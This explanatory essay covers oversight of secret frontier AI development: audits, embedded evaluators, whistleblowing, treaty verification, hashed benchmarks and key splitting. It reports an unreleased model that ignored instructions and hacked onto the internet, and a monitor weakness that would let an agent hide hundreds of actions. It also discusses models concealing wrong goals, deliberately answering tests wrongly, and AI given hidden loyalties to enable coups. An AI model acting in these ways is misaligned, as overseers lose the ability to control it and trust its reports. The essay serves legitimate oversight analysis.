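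### Criticism of the companies' silence

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, said the AI companies' silence had made the affair "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer in the review group, had argued on 20 November that without better information about what AI can do to widely used systems, organisations cannot tell which systems to trust and may abandon some that are sound. He wanted the companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones.

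Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, put more of the blame on the audience, who could have waited for the papers instead of guessing. That was reasonable advice about the lattice result, which the public could read after only two weeks. It is harder to follow for the undisclosed discoveries, because nobody has said when, or whether, the details will come out.

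The companies had a reason for saying nothing. If a company denied every false rumour but declined to comment on a rumour that it could break elliptic curves, people would take its silence as confirmation. To keep a true secret, a company has to stay silent about false rumours too, including those that frighten people. Peikert's proposal has the same problem, because if a company regularly published its failed attacks on RSA and then stopped, a rival would know where to look.

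That argument does not justify how the news came out. As soon as the rumours began, Anthropic could have announced a date for its papers and said that the papers did not concern any system in danger, without describing the method. It had already decided to publish, so it had little left to protect. It could also have agreed on the website's launch date and the session titles with the review group and the workshop's organisers.

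For the undisclosed discoveries, governments could tell more people without telling everyone. Cloudflare's position suggests that companies running much of the internet were briefed early. Changes to those companies' systems protect many customers who will never learn the details. A hospital or a small bank has only the public advice, so it cannot tell whether to replace its old routers or its payment system this year. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that large companies should inventory the encryption they used in the past as well as what they use now, and ask whether anyone has already stolen data that might now become readable. An organisation can do that without knowing which algorithm is weak, and would then know where to spend its money first.

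## Who checks the keeper

A hospital that replaces its encryption on the NSA's advice has to trust people who won't tell it what is wrong with the old encryption. Outsiders have to trust a keeper of dangerous AI knowledge in much the same way. They can't see whether a secret is as dangerous as the keeper claims, how well the keeper guards it, or what the keeper does with it. Critics of secret AI development worry most about the keeper's own use, because a keeper can do great harm with a model even if it never releases the model and nobody steals it.

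### How secrecy concentrates power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument in detail in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task.

He guesses that developers typically announce a new ability three to nine months after gaining it. A developer with AGI would want to extend that delay, he argues, because an announcement could bring public anger, faster rivals or an order to stop. He notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. AGI would also make secrecy easier, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

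Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking that the AI did what its makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak information. Having so few people check matters most if the AI has the wrong goals, because it may try to hide them. Kokotajlo expected hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few faults of this kind. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that its makers wrongly believed was safe.

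If the AI obeyed its makers, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, or start with something smaller. Kokotajlo imagined leaders who feared prosecution for earlier reckless decisions asking their AI how to avoid it. He also expected them to tell the president about the project early. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

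*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would not have that problem. The people who built the systems could also give them hidden loyalties that appeared only after the government depended on the systems.

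Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that publicity would help. One argued that whoever sets the AI's goals has all the power, however many people are watching, and that nobody knows how to let humanity as a whole set them. Kokotajlo accepts that a small group would still make the decisions, but says that it would hear more criticism and the rest of society would have more warning. This benefit is modest, but legislatures and courts need to know about a project before they can restrain it.

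### What happens before release

*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) called AI companies' private internal development a serious threat to society. Several incidents in 2026 made the warning look reasonable. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI apparently took at least ten weeks to tell the public. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said an attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

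Companies often run their internal models without the safeguards they put on public versions. Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use such a model for a huge cyberattack, or get it to hand its own weights to a foreign government. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models. These incidents support the part of Kokotajlo's argument about missed errors, but none of them involved anyone trying to seize power.

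The law reveals little about how developers use their own AI models internally. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but the reports are private and the law sets no minimum standard for them. A single science adviser reviews them for the state. Legislators had planned to make the reports public until companies objected. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good.

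### Secret from whom?

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, how their owners make difficult decisions and why those owners think the systems are safe. He doesn't propose publishing the weights, and he wants them kept from terrorists. If a model could help a small group seize power, publishing its weights would let any small group try. People who worry about theft mainly want to protect weights, training methods and dangerous discoveries, which are largely different from what Kokotajlo wants made public.

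Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay argued that publishing internal test results would show competitors which research was worth copying and help them attract investment. Kokotajlo used to think so too, but he now believes that rivals are already going as fast as they can and that China will learn the important facts by spying. The Soviet Union, after all, knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. One commenter replied that American companies don't spy on one another nearly as well as the Soviets spied on the United States, so published results could still help them.

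Kokotajlo's riskiest suggestion is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. As with Project Glasswing, the company couldn't rely on all of those users to keep others out. Monitoring could limit the damage, and one commenter suggested giving each researcher a small usage allowance and having people check about one conversation in a thousand. But someone trying to copy a model might still learn a lot by collecting answers from several accounts.

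The two sides also conflict over evidence. To show that training gave a model no reason to deceive people, a company has to reveal how it trained the model, which may be one of its most valuable secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, calls this a key sticking point in talks between companies and outside evaluators. The public can read a safety conclusion without learning any secrets, but someone it trusts has to examine the evidence.

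### Auditors

Companies already open their confidential accounts to financial auditors, who publish a conclusion but not the accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI safety and security, with four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
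| AAL-1 | One AI system and a few private documents, usually for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several systems, internal records and staff, for months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
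| AAL-3 | Everything, including the models' inner workings, for years | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

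In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, though both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. The case against trusting a keeper is largely that it might deceive people, and only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch deception. Money is a minor obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

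A thorough audit is itself dangerous, because the auditors see much of what a thief would want. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices on monitored computers, with different auditors covering different areas. They could also run their tests inside protected chips, so that they never see the weights and the company never sees the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small models. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw unfavourable conclusions, so that the company can't easily avoid a bad report through secrecy.

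Auditors also have to be independent. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10–15% of its income. With so few leading AI companies, specialist auditors could hardly stay below that limit, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay them. For AAL-3, they think the money must come from someone other than the company being audited.

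### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

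OpenAI had already held a trial. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them computers that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators were not free to reveal what OpenAI had removed from the summary. The trial is good evidence that such checks are useful, because two outsiders found serious flaws in three weeks under tight security.

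On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture details protects algorithmic insights, but METR must then assess the models without knowing exactly how Anthropic designed them.

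Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove material in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because banks don't choose their examiners. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, a consulting firm, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

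In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six researchers at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may question, though they can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

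Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

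The dispute over Slack is hard to settle because an outsider can't easily tell whether restricting access protects OpenAI's secrets or its reputation. The hacker who broke into the company's messaging systems in 2023 took technical details from staff discussions, so it has good reason to restrict who can read them. But staff are also likely to mention problems in those discussions that never reach a formal report.

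As OpenAI describes them, the four agreements cover how its models behave and how well it monitors them, but not how it guards the weights or decides which discoveries to withhold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic, but it has no power to stop a training run.

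### Employees who speak up

Employees may know things their company doesn't show its evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have protected ways for staff to report concerns. At the highest assurance level, they also want rewards for anyone who reveals a theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

A whistleblower and a leaker may do the same thing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff may become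 more cautious either way. Strict security makes this worse, because a team that reads employees' messages to catch spies will also find employees who complain to evaluators.

A company or a legislature could reduce the problem by naming in advance who may receive whistleblowers' reports. Telling one of these recipients would not count as a leak. The recipients would need the same vetting and secure equipment as anyone else who handled the secret, and they would have to be independent of the keeper. In Kokotajlo's scenario the president already shares the secret, so a whistleblower would need to reach a court or a committee of Congress. Recipients would also need enough access to check accusations, especially if rewards tempted people to invent them.

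### Checks between states

Two governments that agreed to limit AI would have a similar problem. Each would want proof that the other was complying but would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to provide that proof.

In the simplest check, inspectors would visit the data centres a country had declared, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology and reveals little about the models. Chips could instead report their own location, which servers around the world would check by timing their replies. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

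Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A country could keep a record of every job and let the other side rerun a sample in a data centre that both trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. The slow connection would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights.

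Many agreements would depend on keeping the weights secure. If a treaty banned certain uses of a model, inspectors watching the data centre where it ran would learn nothing about a copy running elsewhere, whether it was stolen or secretly made by the host country. A government would also be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors if one of them could leave with the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore include protection against theft among the technologies whose development has to start early, and they say most of the methods they describe need years of research. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are more familiar and can expose many kinds of cheating.

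### Testing knowledge without revealing it

An overseer may need to find out whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon. AI researchers usually test knowledge with a public list of questions and correct answers, but here the list would be a guide for terrorists. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions with only a hash of each answer, which can confirm an answer without revealing it.

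Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, collects a second set of hashed answers, and drops any question that too few experts answered or whose hashed answers don't match. The auditor never sees a readable answer. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

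This makes the answers easier to guess. If a question asks for a common chemical, an attacker can hash every name on a list until one matches. With 10,000 possible answers and a hash that takes one second, the whole list takes

10,000 × 1 second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

Bricman therefore suggested a deliberately slow hash, which takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute. One core would then need a week to hash the list, but 100 cores would finish in under two hours. An honest developer needs only one hash per question, so 1,000 questions would take one core about 17 hours. Bricman also mixes the question into each hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

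A language model can speed up the attack by ranking answers by plausibility. If the right one is among its top 100 guesses, a single core will find it in less than two hours. Bricman replies that a model this close to the answer already contains some of the knowledge, but he concedes that confirmation would be valuable to an attacker. Confirmation might replace a laboratory experiment. Hashmarks are therefore much safer for questions with an enormous number of plausible answers. If there were a trillion, a million cores would need almost two years to try them all.

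The readable questions are also an attention hazard because they can point people to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests hiding the important questions among less sensitive ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and still get every important one wrong. A developer can also lie about its score, and a model may give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. The method is therefore more useful to a developer that wants accurate results about its own model than to an overseer that distrusts the developer.

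A keeper might instead want to prove that it has a dangerous AI, perhaps so that a government will take its warnings seriously. Roman Yampolskiy was early to ask how an inventor could do this without attracting thieves. *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* proposed combining puzzles that only a system with human-level intelligence could solve with a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The proof would hide how the system worked, but thieves would learn who had it, so the inventor would still need protection.

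### One more person who can leak

Most useful checks let somebody else see the secret, or get close to it. By Conjecture's formula, if three people know of a dangerous discovery and each is 99% likely to keep it secret, the chance of a leak is about 3%. Adding six equally reliable overseers raises it to 9%. If 100 people already know, adding the same six raises it only from 63% to 66%. Overseers therefore add much more risk to a secret that only its discoverers know than to one that much of a company already shares.

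More people are also more likely to notice a mistake. If each person has a 30% chance of spotting a serious error in the keeper's plans, three people would catch it 66% of the time and nine people 96% of the time. If a leak and an undetected error would do equal harm, the six overseers are worth having whenever the chance that the plans contain such an error is above about 19%. These figures are illustrative and assume that people judge the plans independently. Colleagues who share the same training and read the same documents tend to miss the same things, which is a good reason to choose overseers from outside.

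### Dividing the keeper's authority

People can restrain a keeper without learning its secrets. A keeper could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among five people so that any three of them could unlock the weights together. For example, the keeper could choose a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then give each person a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points give no information about the key, because a parabola can be drawn through them to cross the axis at any height.

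The number of signatures to require depends on whether the keeper is more worried about betrayal or delay. In this table, each key-holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Who has to agree | Chance that corrupt holders can unlock the weights | Chance that absences prevent access |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | Less than one in a million |
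| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | Less than one in a million | 23% |

Requiring three of five key-holders is much safer than trusting one person, provided the holders are independent. Five officials who owe their jobs to the same president may all obey the same order. The lock also controls only who can open the weights, while Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about how insiders use a model. Once a company's staff are running the model, the key-holders can't see what they ask it to do, so somebody else has to read the records of its use.

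Another approach is to have one body hold the weights and another decide who may use them. A thief who broke into the deciding body would not get the weights, and the body that held them could not lawfully give access to a favoured customer or a politician. But the deciding body would depend on the holder for its information, and the holder's engineers might ignore its decisions. The deciding body would be stronger if it also had some of the key shares and chose the auditors. Even then, it could not stop engineers from copying the weights during training, before anyone had locked them.

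Auditors can divide their work in two ways. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want several independently selected teams to check the same company so that no corrupt or careless team can approve it alone, but this lets several groups see everything. If each team examines only one area, a leak reveals less, but nobody may notice a danger that arises from how the areas fit together. A keeper could use both methods by letting several teams read the records of who used a model and who approved it, while giving only one team access to each part of the training methods. The records would still need protection, but they are less useful to a thief than the methods. A discovery that fits on two pages can't be divided, so the keeper would have to show all of it to a very small number of reviewers, preferably people it did not choose.
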